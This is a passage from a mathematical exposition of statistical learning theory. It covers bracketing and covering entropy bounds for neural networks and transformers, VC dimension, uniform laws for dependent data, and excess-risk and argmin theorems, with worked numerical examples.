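Networks that train only their last layer have the smallest counts. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva, 2026) studies shallow networks with fixed random hidden weights, where least squares fits only the $K$ output weights. Given the hidden weights, the network's output is linear in the output weights, and its Lipschitz constant in those weights is the length of the vector of hidden outputs. In the two-layer example, this length is at most $5|x|$ and the 50 output weights lie in a ball of radius 5, so the entropy is at most $50\log 1{,}001 \approx 345$ instead of 7,980. This bound requires drawing the hidden weights independently of the data. A developer who tries 1,000 random draws and keeps the best has searched the union of 1,000 classes, which adds at most $\log 1{,}000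 \approx 6.9$ to the entropy.

Even $K$ can be larger than the number of coefficients that matter. Ballarin and colleagues prove that the hidden units become more redundant as $K$ grows. The smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix falls at least as fast as $K^{-2/q}$, up to a constant, where the exponent $q$ describes how fast the covering numbers of the hidden-weight set grow. Changing the output weights in some combinations therefore barely changes the function. With a ridge penalty $\lambda$, the error from fitting noise depends on an effective dimension of order at most $1 + (K/\lambda)^{q/(q+2)}$. For $q = 20$ and a fixed penalty, multiplying $K$ by 1,000 multiplies this bound by about 530. The eigenvalue result holds for any hidden weights in the allowed set, so it also applies when those weights are trained.

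Kolmogorov-Arnold networks place the learned functions on the connections. Each connection carries its own curve, usually a spline made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots, and each node adds up its inputs. Boulitsakis Logothetis, Wood and Liò (2026), in *KAPLAN*, use such a network to predict when a clinical event will happen. Their sup-norm bound for a network with $D$ layers and $p$ spline coefficients is

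$$\log N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{G}, \|\cdot\|_\infty) \;\le\; C\,p\,\log(p/\varepsilon),$$

where $C$ equals $D$ plus a constant that depends on the architecture and the bound on the coefficients.

The proof again uses a Lipschitz bound to count brackets. A spline is never larger than its largest coefficient, but its slope can grow in proportion to the number of knots. A change in an early layer passes through up to $D-1$ later layers, so the Lipschitz constant grows at most like $p^{D-1}$. Taking the logarithm turns this power into the factor $D$. With 6 inputs, one hidden layer of 5 nodes, and 14 coefficients on each of the 35 connections, $p = 490$, and the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is at least 8,300.

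Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues let the number of knots grow with the sample size. The class then changes with $n$, so the Blum-DeHardt theorem, which covers one fixed class, does not apply. They use the growth rate of the entropy instead, which a later section explains. The network outputs the logarithm of the hazard, the momentary risk of the event, and they convert brackets for the log-hazard into brackets for the probability density of the data. If the log-hazards are at most $b$ in absolute value, the conversion adds about $1.5b$ to the logarithm in the entropy bound.

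Transformers, the architecture of large language models, compute weighted averages over a sequence of tokens. Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, bound the covering numbers of a transformer with two encoder blocks and inputs in $[0,1]^d$. Let $N$ be its number of parameters, $P$ the number of tokens, $D$ now the dimension of each token's vector, and $M$ the largest absolute value of a parameter. Then

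$$\log N(\eta, \mathcal{T}, \|\cdot\|_\infty) \;\le\; N\,\log\!\left(\frac{1224256\;P^4 D^{22} M^{26}}{\eta}\right).$$

As with sparse networks, the bracketing entropy at $\varepsilon$ is at most the right-hand side at $\eta = \varepsilon/2$. In the architecture, $d = 10$ inputs and $P = 128$ tokens give $D = 14$ and $N = 20{,}006$. With $M = 10$, the entropy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is at most about 3.1 million, or 154 per parameter.

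Counting the functions a network can represent is a cruder argument, but it gives a smaller entropy bound for this transformer. A parameter stored in 32 bits has at most $2^{32}$ possible values, so a network with $N$ such parameters can represent at most $2^{32N}$ functions. Each function is a bracket of size zero, so the entropy is at most $32N\log 2 \approx 22.2N$ at every $\varepsilon$. For this transformer that is about 444,000, a seventh of the covering bound. For the two-layer network, the Lipschitz count gives the smaller bound, at 7.6 per weight.

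Shi and Liao let the network grow with the sample size and study how fast its error falls, so large constants inside the logarithm matter little for their result. These constants matter much more in a finite-sample bound that uses the entropy of a particular network.

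## Necessary conditions and dependent data

The Lipschitz counts in the previous section require bounded weights, and they do not cover the 0-1 loss of a ReLU classifier whose hidden units can all be inactive on the same inputs. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how many labellings a class can fit, handles both unbounded weights and this loss. It also leads to a converse of the Blum-DeHardt theorem, and the brackets it provides give uniform laws for dependent data.

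### Shattering and VC dimension

A class $\mathcal{C}$ of sets shatters a finite set $D$ of points if every subset of $D$ equals $C \cap D$ for some $C$ in the class. The VC dimension of $\mathcal{C}$ is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. A classifier with outputs 0 and 1 corresponds to the set of inputs where it outputs 1, so a class of classifiers shatters $D$ if it can fit every labelling of $D$.

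Half-lines $(-\infty,t]$ shatter any single point, but no half-line contains the larger of two points without the smaller, so their VC dimension is 1. Half-planes have VC dimension 3. The finite subsets of $[0,1]$, the memorising class, have infinite VC dimension.

By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $V$ picks out at most $(n+1)^V$ subsets of $n$ points. A class of dimension 3 therefore fits at most about $10^9$ of the $10^{301}$ labellings of 1,000 points. For independent data and a countable class, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the strong uniform law holds if and only if

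$$\frac{1}{n}\log\big(\text{number of subsets of the sample that } \mathcal{C} \text{ picks out}\big) \to 0 \quad \text{in probability.}$$

Finite VC dimension is enough under every distribution, because $V\log(n+1)/n \to 0$.

Talagrand later characterized when the law fails, as Adams and Nobel (2010) recount in *Uniform Convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes under Ergodic Sampling*. If $P$ has no atoms, the law fails exactly when, for some region $A$ of positive probability, the class with probability one shatters the sample points in $A$, however many there are. Such a class can fit any labels on that part of the data.

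### One partition for every set

Adams and Nobel (2010) proved in *Uniform Approximation of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes* that a separable class of sets with finite VC dimension has finite bracketing numbers in $L_1(P)$ under every distribution $P$. Here, a class is separable if it has a countable subclass such that every set in the class is the pointwise limit of a sequence from that subclass.

The proof cuts the data space into finitely many cells. A set $C$ splits a cell if both $C$ and its complement have positive probability there, and the boundary of $C$ is the union of the cells it splits. Adams and Nobel show that, if the VC dimension is finite, then for every $\varepsilon$ a single finite partition gives every member of the class a boundary of probability at most $\varepsilon$. For half-lines, 100 intervals of probability 0.01 each work at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, since each half-line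 splits at most one of them.

The partition gives a bracket for each set $C$. The lower endpoint is the union of the cells inside $C$, the upper endpoint is the union of the cells that meet $C$, and the two differ by the boundary of $C$. With $m$ cells there are at most $2^m$ lower endpoints and $2^m$ upper ones, so there are at most $4^m$ brackets. However, a cell may lie inside $C$ except for a set of probability zero. For a countable class, we can collect all these exceptional points in one extra cell, which still has probability zero, and the bound becomes $4^{m+1}$. The argument extends to separable classes because a pointwise limit of sets in the class lies in one of the same brackets.

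The memorising class shows why this detail matters. Under the uniform distribution, a finite set does not split any cell, so every boundary is empty. But the union of the exceptional points over all finite sets is $[0,1]$, and the bracketing numbers are infinite.

To prove that the partition exists, Adams and Nobel suppose instead that under every finite partition, some set in the class has a boundary of probability above a fixed $\eta$. They then construct arbitrarily many sets in the class that are Boolean independent, meaning that every combination of "inside" and "outside" occurs at some point. Label $2^k$ such sets $C(U)$, one for each subset $U$ of $\{1, \dots, k\}$. For each $i$, choose a point $x_i$ that lies in $C(U)$ if and only if $U$ contains $i$. Then $C(U)$ contains exactly the points $x_i$ with $i$ in $U$, so the class shatters $x_1, \dots, x_k$. Since $k$ is arbitrary, the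 VC dimension is infinite.

The converse is false for a single distribution. Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension, because they can pick out any subset of points on a circle, but they have finite bracketing numbers under every distribution with a density. Under the uniform distribution on the circle, the polygon whose corners are the data points contains the whole sample but has probability zero, so the uniform law fails.

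### From sets to functions

For real-valued functions, the same result follows from their level sets $\{x : f(x) \le \alpha\}$. Suppose that for each $\alpha$ these sets, as $f$ varies, form a separable class of finite VC dimension, and that every $f$ has values in $[-M,M]$. Adams and Nobel approximate $f$ from above by a staircase with $K$ steps,

$$\tilde f(x) = M - \frac{2M}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1\{f(x) \le \alpha_j\}, \qquad \alpha_j = M - \frac{2Mj}{K},$$

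which exceeds $f$ by at most $2M/K$. Each indicator lies in one of finitely many brackets, and replacing the indicators by the endpoints of these brackets gives a bracket for $f$. If $2M/K \le \varepsilon$ and the brackets for the level sets have size $\varepsilon/2M$, the bracket for $f$ has size at most $2\varepsilon$. The number of brackets is at most the product of the numbers for the $K$ levels.

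This product can be much larger than necessary. For non-decreasing functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, there are 200 levels with 200 brackets each, so the product bounds the entropy at size 0.02 by $200\log 200 \approx 1{,}060$. The direct count from the section on brackets gives 277 because it uses the nesting of each function's level sets.

If the functions are unbounded, the class must have an integrable envelope. Clipping each function to $[-M,M]$ leaves the level sets between $-M$ and $M$ unchanged, so the clipped class still has finitely many $\varepsilon$-brackets. For large enough $M$, the truncation argument from the section on the envelope turns these brackets into brackets of size at most $3\varepsilon$ for the original functions.

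### Networks whose weights have no bound

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU classifier with $W$ parameters in $L$ layers has VC dimension at most of order $WL\log W$, for arbitrary real weights. Some networks reach order $WL\log(W/L)$.

The upper bound comes from counting the labellings of $N$ fixed inputs as the weights vary. The weight space splits into regions in which each hidden unit stays active or stays inactive on each input. Within a region, each output is a polynomial in the weights, and a theorem of Warren limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can produce. The number of labellings therefore grows only like a power of $N$. Shattering requires $2^N$ labellings, so the network cannot shatter arbitrarily many inputs. The functions $\sin(x/\theta)$ from the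 previous section have a single parameter but lack this polynomial structure. Their signs can fit arbitrarily many points, and their uniform law fails.

A classifier's errors form a class with the same VC dimension as the classifiers themselves, because on any labeled sample each pattern of predictions corresponds to exactly one pattern of errors. The class of errors is also separable, since we can approximate any network by one with rational weights and a slightly lower output bias. The 0-1 loss of a ReLU network of fixed size therefore satisfies the strong uniform law under every distribution, with no restriction on the weights.

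A network with 20 inputs, three hidden layers of 50 units, and biases throughout has 6,201 parameters. The explicit bound of Bartlett and colleagues on its VC dimension is about 257,000. Counting functions, as in the previous section, gives a smaller bound. With 32-bit parameters, the network can represent at most $2^{32 \times 6{,}201}$ functions. Shattering $N$ points requires $2^N$ functions, so the VC dimension is at most $32 \times 6{,}201 = 198{,}432$.

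Similar results hold for transformers. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study hard attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score. They bound the VC dimension by order $LW\log(TW)$ for inputs of $T$ tokens and construct transformers that nearly reach this bound. The polynomial argument does not apply to softmax attention, which involves exponentials. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, use a theorem of Khovanskii on systems of polynomials and exponentials. For a fixed architecture with arbitrary real weights, they bound the VC dimension by order $n^4$, where $n$ is now the input length. Attention uses one exponential per pair of positions, or order $n^2$ in total, and the bound grows with the square of that number. The best lower bound is of order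 $n$.

For networks with real-valued outputs, however, unbounded weights leave no finite envelope. A class that contains $c\,\sigma(x)$ for every $c > 0$ fails the uniform law for the same reason as the functions $x/\theta$ in the previous section. Clipping the outputs to $[-R,R]$ restores a constant envelope without increasing the VC dimension of the level sets. If $y$ has a finite second moment, the squared error of the clipped networks then has an integrable envelope, and the preservation theorem of van der Vaart and Wellner gives the uniform law. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) clip in this way in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*. Their class contains all transformers of a given size, with no bound on the weights, and they prove that a large enough transformer trained on enough regression tasks comes arbitrarily close to the best possible predictor.

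### When finite bracketing numbers are necessary

The Blum-DeHardt theorem has a converse if the uniform law must hold under every distribution. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a separable, uniformly bounded class of measurable functions on a standard space. Van Handel proves that the following are equivalent:

- $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies the strong uniform law under every distribution.
- Its $L_1(P)$ bracketing numbers are finite for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every $P$.
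- Its $L_1(P)$ covering numbers are finite for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every $P$.
- It contains no Boolean $\sigma$-independent sequence.

A sequence $f_1, f_2, \dots$ is Boolean $\sigma$-independent if there are levels $\alpha < \beta$ such that, for every set $S$ of indices, some point $x$ has $f_j(x) < \alpha$ for all $j$ in $S$ and $f_j(x) > \beta$ for all other $j$. The odd-numbered binary digits of a number in $[0,1]$ are an example, since any infinite pattern of zeros and ones can occupy those positions. These digits fail the uniform law under the uniform distribution for the same reason as the digit classifiers in the first section. Van Handel shows that every $\sigma$-independent sequence fails the uniform law under some distribution, and that a class with an infinite bracketing number must contain a $\sigma$-independent sequence.

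Assuming uniform boundedness loses little generality if the law must hold under every distribution. *Uniform Glivenko–Cantelli Classes* (Caramanis, 2000) shows that a class satisfying the law under every distribution is uniformly bounded once we subtract a constant from each function. Otherwise it would contain functions $f_k$ and points $x_k, y_k$ with $|f_k(x_k) - f_k(y_k)| > 8^k$. Under a distribution that gives $x_k$ and $y_k$ probability $2^{-(k+1)}$ each, the envelope of the centred class has a mean of at least $4^k/2$ for every $k$, so it is not integrable and the strong law fails.

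Separability here means that a countable subclass can approximate each member at any finite set of points, which is a weaker condition than the one Adams and Nobel use. The memorising class on $[0,1]$ is not separable in this sense, because any countable collection of finite sets misses some point $x$ and so cannot approximate $\{x\}$ at $x$. This class has finite covering numbers but fails the uniform law, so the equivalence does not hold without separability.

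A measurable space is standard if a one-to-one map, measurable in both directions, identifies it with a complete separable metric space and its Borel sets. The usual spaces of images, real vectors and token sequences are all standard. The proof uses this assumption to find a single point that satisfies infinitely many conditions at once. Van Handel's counterexamples on other spaces depend on extra axioms of set theory.

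The equivalence can fail for a single distribution. Suppose a data point is an infinite sequence of independent bits, where bit $j$ equals 1 with probability $1/\sqrt{j}$, and let $f_j$ return bit $j$.

- **The uniform law holds.** The probability that bit $j$ equals 1 in at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $n$ data points is at most $2^n j^{-\varepsilon n/2}$. For large $n$, these bounds add up to at most $J\,2^{-n}$ over all $j > J$, if $J \ge 16^{1/\varepsilon}$. By the first Borel-Cantelli lemma, the event eventually stops occurring for any $j > J$, and the ordinary law covers the first $J$ bits.
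- **The bracketing numbers are infinite for $\varepsilon < 1$.** The probabilities $1/\sqrt j$ have an infinite sum, so in any finite cover some bracket contains functions whose probabilities also have an infinite sum. By the second Borel-Cantelli lemma, almost every data point has a 1 among those bits, so the upper endpoint is at least 1 almost everywhere. The lower endpoint is at most 0 almost everywhere, because the probabilities in the bracket tend to zero.

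If the bits are fair coins instead, the class fails the uniform law, as van Handel's theorem requires.

### Finite bracketing numbers give no rate

Every class of sets on a countable space satisfies the uniform law. Given $\varepsilon$, choose $m$ points whose complement $R$ has probability at most $\varepsilon$. The indicator of every set then lies in one of the $2^m$ brackets $[1_B, 1_{B \cup R}]$, where $B$ is a subset of the $m$ points. Finite token sequences form a countable space, so the class of all text classifiers, including those that memorise their training data, satisfies the strong uniform law under every distribution.

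The law has little practical value for this class. If the data are uniform on $10^{12}$ texts, a classifier that memorises a million training texts has a generalisation gap of at least 0.999999. No sample size works for all distributions, because the data can always be uniform on a larger set of texts. Under measurability conditions, a single sample size can work for all distributions if and only if the class of sets has finite VC dimension.

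Even when the VC dimension is finite, bracketing numbers do not determine the rate. Van Handel's class of VC dimension two, from the section on brackets, consists of the lines of finite projective planes. For a prime $q$, such a plane has $q^2+q+1$ points and equally many lines, each line has $q+1$ points, and exactly one line passes through any two points. If a line contains three given points, no line contains exactly two of them, so the lines shatter no set of three points.

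Yet no small partition works for all the lines at once. In a plane with 10,303 points ($q = 101$), for any partition into seven cells, some line splits cells that together contain more than half of the points. Van Handel's class combines the lines of ever larger planes, and which planes receive substantial probability depends on the distribution. If a plane with at least $4 \times 81^N$ points has probability one half, covering the class takes more than $N$ brackets of size 1/4. By choosing large enough planes at each scale, van Handel makes the bracketing numbers grow faster than any given function of $1/\varepsilon$.

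For independent data, VC theory gives a rate that does not depend on the distribution. The uniform deviation satisfies

$$\Pr(\Delta_n > t) \;\le\; c_1 (n+1)^V e^{-c_2 n t^2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on neither the class nor $P$. With $V = 2$, the deviation is of order at most $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$ even under distributions that make the bracketing numbers explode.

### Symmetrisation needs independence

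The proof of this inequality uses symmetrisation.

1. **Add a second sample.** Draw $X'_1, \dots, X'_n$ independently from $P$, and write $P'_n f$ for the average over them. If $P_n f$ is far from $P f$ for some $f$, then for large enough $n$ it is also likely to be far from $P'_n f$.
2. **Attach random signs.** The difference $P_n f - P'_n f$ is the average of the terms $f(X_i) - f(X'_i)$. Swapping $X_i$ and $X'_i$ reverses the sign of one term and leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so we can multiply each term by an independent random sign.
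3. **Fix the data.** With the $2n$ points held fixed, only the signs are random. The class picks out at most $(2n+1)^V$ subsets of the points, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one and the probabilities add up.

Step 2 fails for dependent data. Suppose a sensor repeats each reading 100 times before drawing a new one. Swapping a single reading would interrupt a run of identical readings, producing a sequence the sensor never generates. The conclusion fails too, because 10,000 readings contain only about 100 independent values.

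### Brackets and the ergodic theorem

The Blum-DeHardt proof uses probability only to show that each bracket endpoint's average converges, and that convergence does not require independence. A sequence is stationary if shifting it in time leaves its joint distribution unchanged. A stationary sequence is ergodic if the probability that one event occurs now and another occurs $k$ steps later, averaged over $k = 1, \dots, m$, tends to the product of their probabilities as $m$ grows. For a stationary ergodic sequence, the ergodic theorem gives $P_n g \to P g$ with probability one for every integrable $g$. Finite $L_1(P)$ bracketing numbers therefore imply the strong uniform law for every stationary ergodic sequence whose points each have distribution $P$.

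By the Adams-Nobel theorem, this covers every separable class of finite VC dimension. Van Handel extends the result to stationary sequences that are not ergodic, where the limits are random. For example, if one of two biased coins is chosen at random and flipped forever, averages converge uniformly to their expected values under the chosen coin. *The Gap Dimension and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers for Ergodic Processes* (2010) treats real-valued classes using a version of VC dimension that ignores differences smaller than a given size between function values.

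Separability matters more when the data are dependent. Repeatedly rotating a uniformly random point on the unit circle by a fixed irrational angle produces a stationary, ergodic sequence. The class of full orbits, each containing all past and future positions of one point, has VC dimension 1 because distinct orbits are disjoint. Each orbit is countable, so it has probability zero. Adams and Nobel observe that the whole sample lies in a single orbit, so the uniform deviation is 1 at every $n$. Independent uniform points lie in different orbits with probability one, so their uniform deviation is $1/n$. The class is not separable, because no countable subclass can approximate it.

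The order of the supremum and the expectation also matters. Adams and Nobel (2014), in *Entropy and the Uniform Mean Ergodic Theorem for a Family of Sets*, characterise the classes for which

$$\sup_{C \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}\,|P_n 1_C - P(C)| \to 0$$

under every ergodic transformation that preserves $P$. The condition is that the entropy of the partition generated by $n$ sets from the class grows more slowly than $n$. For independent data the limit holds for every class, including the memorising one, because each expectation is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. It therefore gives no protection to a developer who picks the set after seeing the data.

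### Mixing and rates

The ergodic theorem has no rate, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow. To obtain rates, researchers limit how strongly the future depends on the past. The most common limit uses the $\beta$-mixing coefficient

$$\beta(j) = \sup_k\, \mathbb{E}\, \sup_B \big|\Pr(B \mid X_1, \dots, X_k) - \Pr(B)\big|,$$

where $B$ ranges over events that depend only on $X_{k+j}, X_{k+j+1}, \dots$. The sequence is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(j) \to 0$.

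A standard proof cuts the data into blocks of length $a$ and keeps every other block. Replacing the kept blocks by independent ones changes any probability by at most $\beta(a)$ times the number of blocks, and symmetrisation then works block by block. With 10,000 points and $a = 50$, there are 100 kept blocks. If $\beta(j) = e^{-j/5}$, the bound on the change is less than 0.005. If $\beta(j) = 1/j$, the bound exceeds 1, and reducing it to 0.01 takes blocks of about 700 points, which leaves only seven kept blocks. Nobel and Dembo showed that uniform laws without a rate carry over from independent data to every stationary $\beta$-mixing process with the same marginal distribution.

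Some simple processes never mix in this sense. Let $X_t = (X_{t-1} + \xi_t)/2$, where the $\xi_t$ are independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. The binary digits of $X_t$ are the past flips, so all the digits of $X_k$ reappear in $X_{k+j}$, shifted by $j$ places, and $\beta(j) = 1$ for every $j$. The process is still stationary and ergodic, so the bracketing theorem applies.

Phandoidaen and Richter (2021) measure dependence in *Empirical process theory for locally stationary processes* by how much $X_t$ changes when a fresh random draw replaces the shock $k$ steps earlier. In the coin-flip process the change is at most $2^{-(k+1)}$. The norm that measures the brackets in their limit theorem includes this decay, so slower decay makes the bracketing entropy larger. The theorem requires functions that vary smoothly with the data, which excludes the 0-1 loss.

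### Networks trained on dependent data

Brown (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data*, studies fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without assuming bounded weights, sparse weights, or inputs from a bounded region, as most theory for deep networks on time series does. Brown replaces covering numbers with the pseudo-dimension, which extends VC dimension to real-valued functions and stays finite for unbounded weights. The data must have sub-Gaussian tails and be $\beta$-mixing, with $\beta(j)$ falling exponentially or like a power of $j$. They need not be stationary, so the results cover an autoregression that starts from a fixed historical value.

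If $\beta(j)$ falls exponentially, the squared estimation error is of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $s$ is the smoothness of the target function and $d$ the number of inputs. This matches the best possible rate for regression on independent data. For $s = 2$ and $d = 20$ the rate is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the squared error takes about 64 times as much data.

Rates can be much slower when correlations fade slowly. Moldavskaya (2026), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization for Machine Learning under Long-Range Dependence*, studies smooth parametric models trained on data from a stationary Gaussian sequence. The correlation between points $h$ steps apart falls roughly like $h^{-\alpha}$ with $0 < \alpha < 1$, so the correlations sum to infinity. The paper assumes a compact parameter set, a loss that is Lipschitz in the parameters, and square-integrable envelopes.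 The compactness lemma therefore gives finite bracketing numbers, and because the sequence is ergodic, the uniform law holds.

The error in the learned parameters is of order $n^{-\alpha m/2}$ up to slowly varying factors, where $m$ is a whole number with $\alpha m < 1$, determined by how the gradient of the loss depends on the Gaussian sequence. For independent data the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. In Moldavskaya's examples, $m = 1$ for classification with a lagged threshold and $m = 2$ for one-step linear prediction. With $\alpha = 0.4$, halving the error takes 32 times as much data in the first case and about 5.7 times in the second, compared with four times for independent data. Using a power of time to give older or newer observations more weight changes the constant but not the exponent.

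## What the uniform law guarantees for a trained model

If a class satisfies the uniform law, then for large $n$ every model in the class has a training loss close to its expected loss. If training also nearly minimizes the training loss over the class, the trained model's expected loss is close to the smallest in the class.

### The excess-risk inequality

Let $\hat f$ be the loss function of the trained model, and suppose that training comes within $\eta$ of the smallest possible training loss:

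$$P_n \hat f \;\le\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} P_n f + \eta.$$

The excess risk of $\hat f$ is the amount by which $P\hat f$ exceeds the infimum of $P f$ over the class. For any $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$,

$$P\hat f - P f = (P\hat f - P_n \hat f) + (P_n \hat f - P_n f) + (P_n f - P f).$$

The uniform deviation $\Delta_n$ bounds the first and third differences, and $\eta$ bounds the second. Since $P f$ can be as close to the infimum as we like,

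$$P\hat f - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} P f \;\le\; 2\Delta_n + \eta.$$

The factor of 2 is necessary. If two classifiers have true error rates of 10% and 14% and the uniform deviation is two percentage points, both can have a training error of 12%, and training may return the worse one.

A model can have a small excess risk and a large generalisation gap. In the first section's memorising example, every classifier has expected loss 1. The classifier that memorises the training inputs has a gap of 1 but an excess risk of 0, because no classifier in the class has a lower expected loss. If the class also contains the classifier that outputs 1 everywhere, which is always right, then both classifiers have zero training loss, and a procedure that picks the memorising one has an excess risk of 1 at every sample size.

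### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Let $R^*$ be the smallest expected loss that any function could achieve, inside the class or outside it. Then

$$P\hat f - R^* \;\le\; \underbrace{\inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} P f - R^*}_{\text{approximation}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\Delta_n}_{\text{estimation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Suppose the best possible classifier misclassifies 5% of inputs and the best network of a given size misclassifies 7%. If the uniform deviation is one percentage point and training stops half a point above the minimum training error, the trained network misclassifies at most 9.5% of inputs.

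Of the three errors, more data reduces only the estimation error. A larger class reduces the approximation error but usually increases $\Delta_n$. The uniform law gives no information about $\eta$, and for neural networks the smallest possible training loss is usually unknown. But with a non-negative loss, $\eta$ is at most the training loss, so a network with a training loss of 0.01 is within 0.01 of the minimum. The bound on the generalisation gap does not involve $\eta$, so it holds even for a badly trained network.

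### The argmin theorem

The excess-risk inequality concerns the loss and not the weights. Write $M(\theta) = P f_\theta$ and $M_n(\theta) = P_n f_\theta$, and suppose that

- $\sup_\theta |M_n(\theta) - M(\theta)| \to 0$ with probability one;
- $M_n(\hat\theta_n) \le \inf_\theta M_n(\theta) + \eta_n$ with $\eta_n \to 0$;
- $M$ has a well-separated minimiser $\theta_0$, meaning that for every $\rho > 0$ the infimum of $M$ over all $\theta$ at distance at least $\rho$ from $\theta_0$ is larger than $M(\theta_0)$.

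Then $\hat\theta_n \to \theta_0$ with probability one. By the excess-risk inequality, $M(\hat\theta_n) - M(\theta_0)$ is at most $2\Delta_n + \eta_n$, which tends to zero. For every $\theta$ outside the ball of radius $\rho$ around $\theta_0$, $M(\theta) - M(\theta_0)$ is at least some fixed positive number. So $\hat\theta_n$ is inside the ball for all large enough $n$.

If the parameter set is compact and $M$ is continuous, a unique minimiser is well separated. On an unbounded set it may not be. For example, $M(\theta) = \theta^2/(1+\theta^4)$ has its only minimum at 0 but also tends to 0 at infinity, so the estimates can diverge while the excess risk tends to 0. This divergence does not matter to a developer who cares only about the loss.

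Wellner also uses the uniform law to show that if $\hat\theta_n \to \theta_0$ and $M$ is continuous at $\theta_0$, then the training loss $M_n(\hat\theta_n)$ converges to $M(\theta_0)$. The ordinary law does not imply this, because it applies to one fixed $\theta$ at a time.

### Wald's one-sided theorem

A one-sided version of the uniform law is enough for the parameters to converge. If $f$ in the three-part split above is the best function $f_{\theta_0}$, the third difference involves one fixed function, so the ordinary law of large numbers covers it. Training can then go wrong only if a bad model's training loss falls well below its expected loss. A training loss far above the expected loss does no harm, except at $\theta_0$ itself.

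Wellner gives a one-sided uniform law due to Le Cam. Restated for losses, it assumes that $\Theta$ is compact, that $f_\theta(x)$ never exceeds the limit of its values at nearby parameters (lower semicontinuity), and that $f_\theta \ge -F$ for an integrable $F$. The infimum of $f_\theta(x)$ over any small ball of parameters must also be measurable. Then, with probability one,

$$\liminf_{n \to \infty}\; \inf_{\theta \in S} P_n f_\theta \;\ge\; \inf_{\theta \in S} P f_\theta \qquad \text{for every compact } S \subseteq \Theta.$$

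The proof uses only the lower endpoints of the brackets in the compactness lemma. Finitely many small balls cover $S$, and the ordinary law of large numbers applies to the infimum of the losses over each ball. Now take $S$ to be the set of parameters at distance at least $\rho$ from a unique minimiser $\theta_0$. Eventually the training loss at every parameter in $S$ exceeds the training loss at $\theta_0$ by a fixed margin, so $\hat\theta_n$ is then outside $S$.

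Abraham Wald proved this kind of theorem in 1949 for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter under which the data have the highest probability density. The loss is $f_\theta = \log p_{\theta_0} - \log p_\theta$, where $p_\theta$ is the density for parameter $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ is the true parameter. This loss can be infinite. For example, let the model be the uniform distribution on $[0,\theta]$ with $1 \le \theta \le 10$, and let $\theta_0 = 5$. Any $\theta < 5$ gives density zero to data points between $\theta$ and 5, so its expected loss is infinite and the class has no integrable envelope. The one-sided conditions still hold because the loss is never below $-\log 5$. The estimate, which is the largest data point once that exceeds 1, converges to 5.

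A non-negative loss satisfies the lower bound with $F = 0$ and needs no moment conditions, but the trained parameter can then converge to the best one without its expected loss converging to the minimum. Suppose a model predicts $y$ by $\theta x$ with $|\theta| \le 1$ and squared error, where $y$ is standard normal noise independent of $x$, and $x$ has an infinite second moment. The best parameter is $\theta = 0$, with expected loss 1, and every other $\theta$ has infinite expected loss. The trained $\hat\theta_n$ tends to 0, as the theorem guarantees, but with probability one it never equals 0, so every trained model has infinite expected loss.

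### When many weight settings give the same function

Wald's theorem requires different parameters to give different distributions, and neural networks violate this. Reordering 50 hidden units gives about $3 \times 10^{64}$ weight settings with identical outputs, and the rescaling of ReLU units described earlier gives infinitely many more.

A weaker form of the argmin theorem holds when $M$ has more than one minimiser. Let $\Theta_0$ be the set of all minimisers of $M$, and replace the distance to $\theta_0$ by the distance to $\Theta_0$. If, for each neighbourhood of $\Theta_0$, $M$ exceeds its minimum by some fixed margin outside that neighbourhood, the same proof shows that the distance from $\hat\theta_n$ to $\Theta_0$ tends to zero. The weights may never converge, since each retraining can end near a different member of $\Theta_0$.

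If all the settings in $\Theta_0$ represent the same function, and the weights range over a compact set on which the network is continuous, the trained network's outputs still converge to that function. If the settings represent different functions, only the expected loss is guaranteed to converge. For example, patient records might contain two measurements that always agree under $P$. A network that reads the first has the same expected loss as a network that reads the second, and no amount of data from $P$ can distinguish them. Their predictions differ when a faulty sensor makes the measurements disagree.

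### What the guarantee leaves out

**New data from another distribution.** The faulty sensor changes $P$, so the uniform law gives no guarantee for the new data. A separate bound covers small changes. If every event's probability changes by at most $\tau$, the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1 also changes by at most $\tau$. For example, if 5% of new inputs come from an unfamiliar source, an error rate of 7% can rise to at most 12%.

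The statement $\Delta_n \to 0$ does not determine how large a sample is needed, because it allows any speed of convergence. For example, the class of all text classifiers satisfies the strong law under every distribution, as the previous section explained, yet it includes classifiers that memorise any dataset anyone could collect.

**A class that changes with $n$.** The law holds the class fixed while $n$ grows, but developers with more data usually train larger networks.

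### Classes that grow with the sample

Let $\mathcal{F}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{F}_2 \subseteq \dots$ be classes that each satisfy the strong law. For instance, $\mathcal{F}_k$ could contain the losses of networks with at most $k$ hidden units and weights of size at most $k$. A developer with $n$ data points trains in $\mathcal{F}_{k(n)}$, where $k(n)$ grows with $n$. The law for each class does not show that the deviation over $\mathcal{F}_{k(n)}$ tends to zero. We also cannot apply the law to the union of all the classes, because networks of every size together can fit any labels on any number of distinct inputs.

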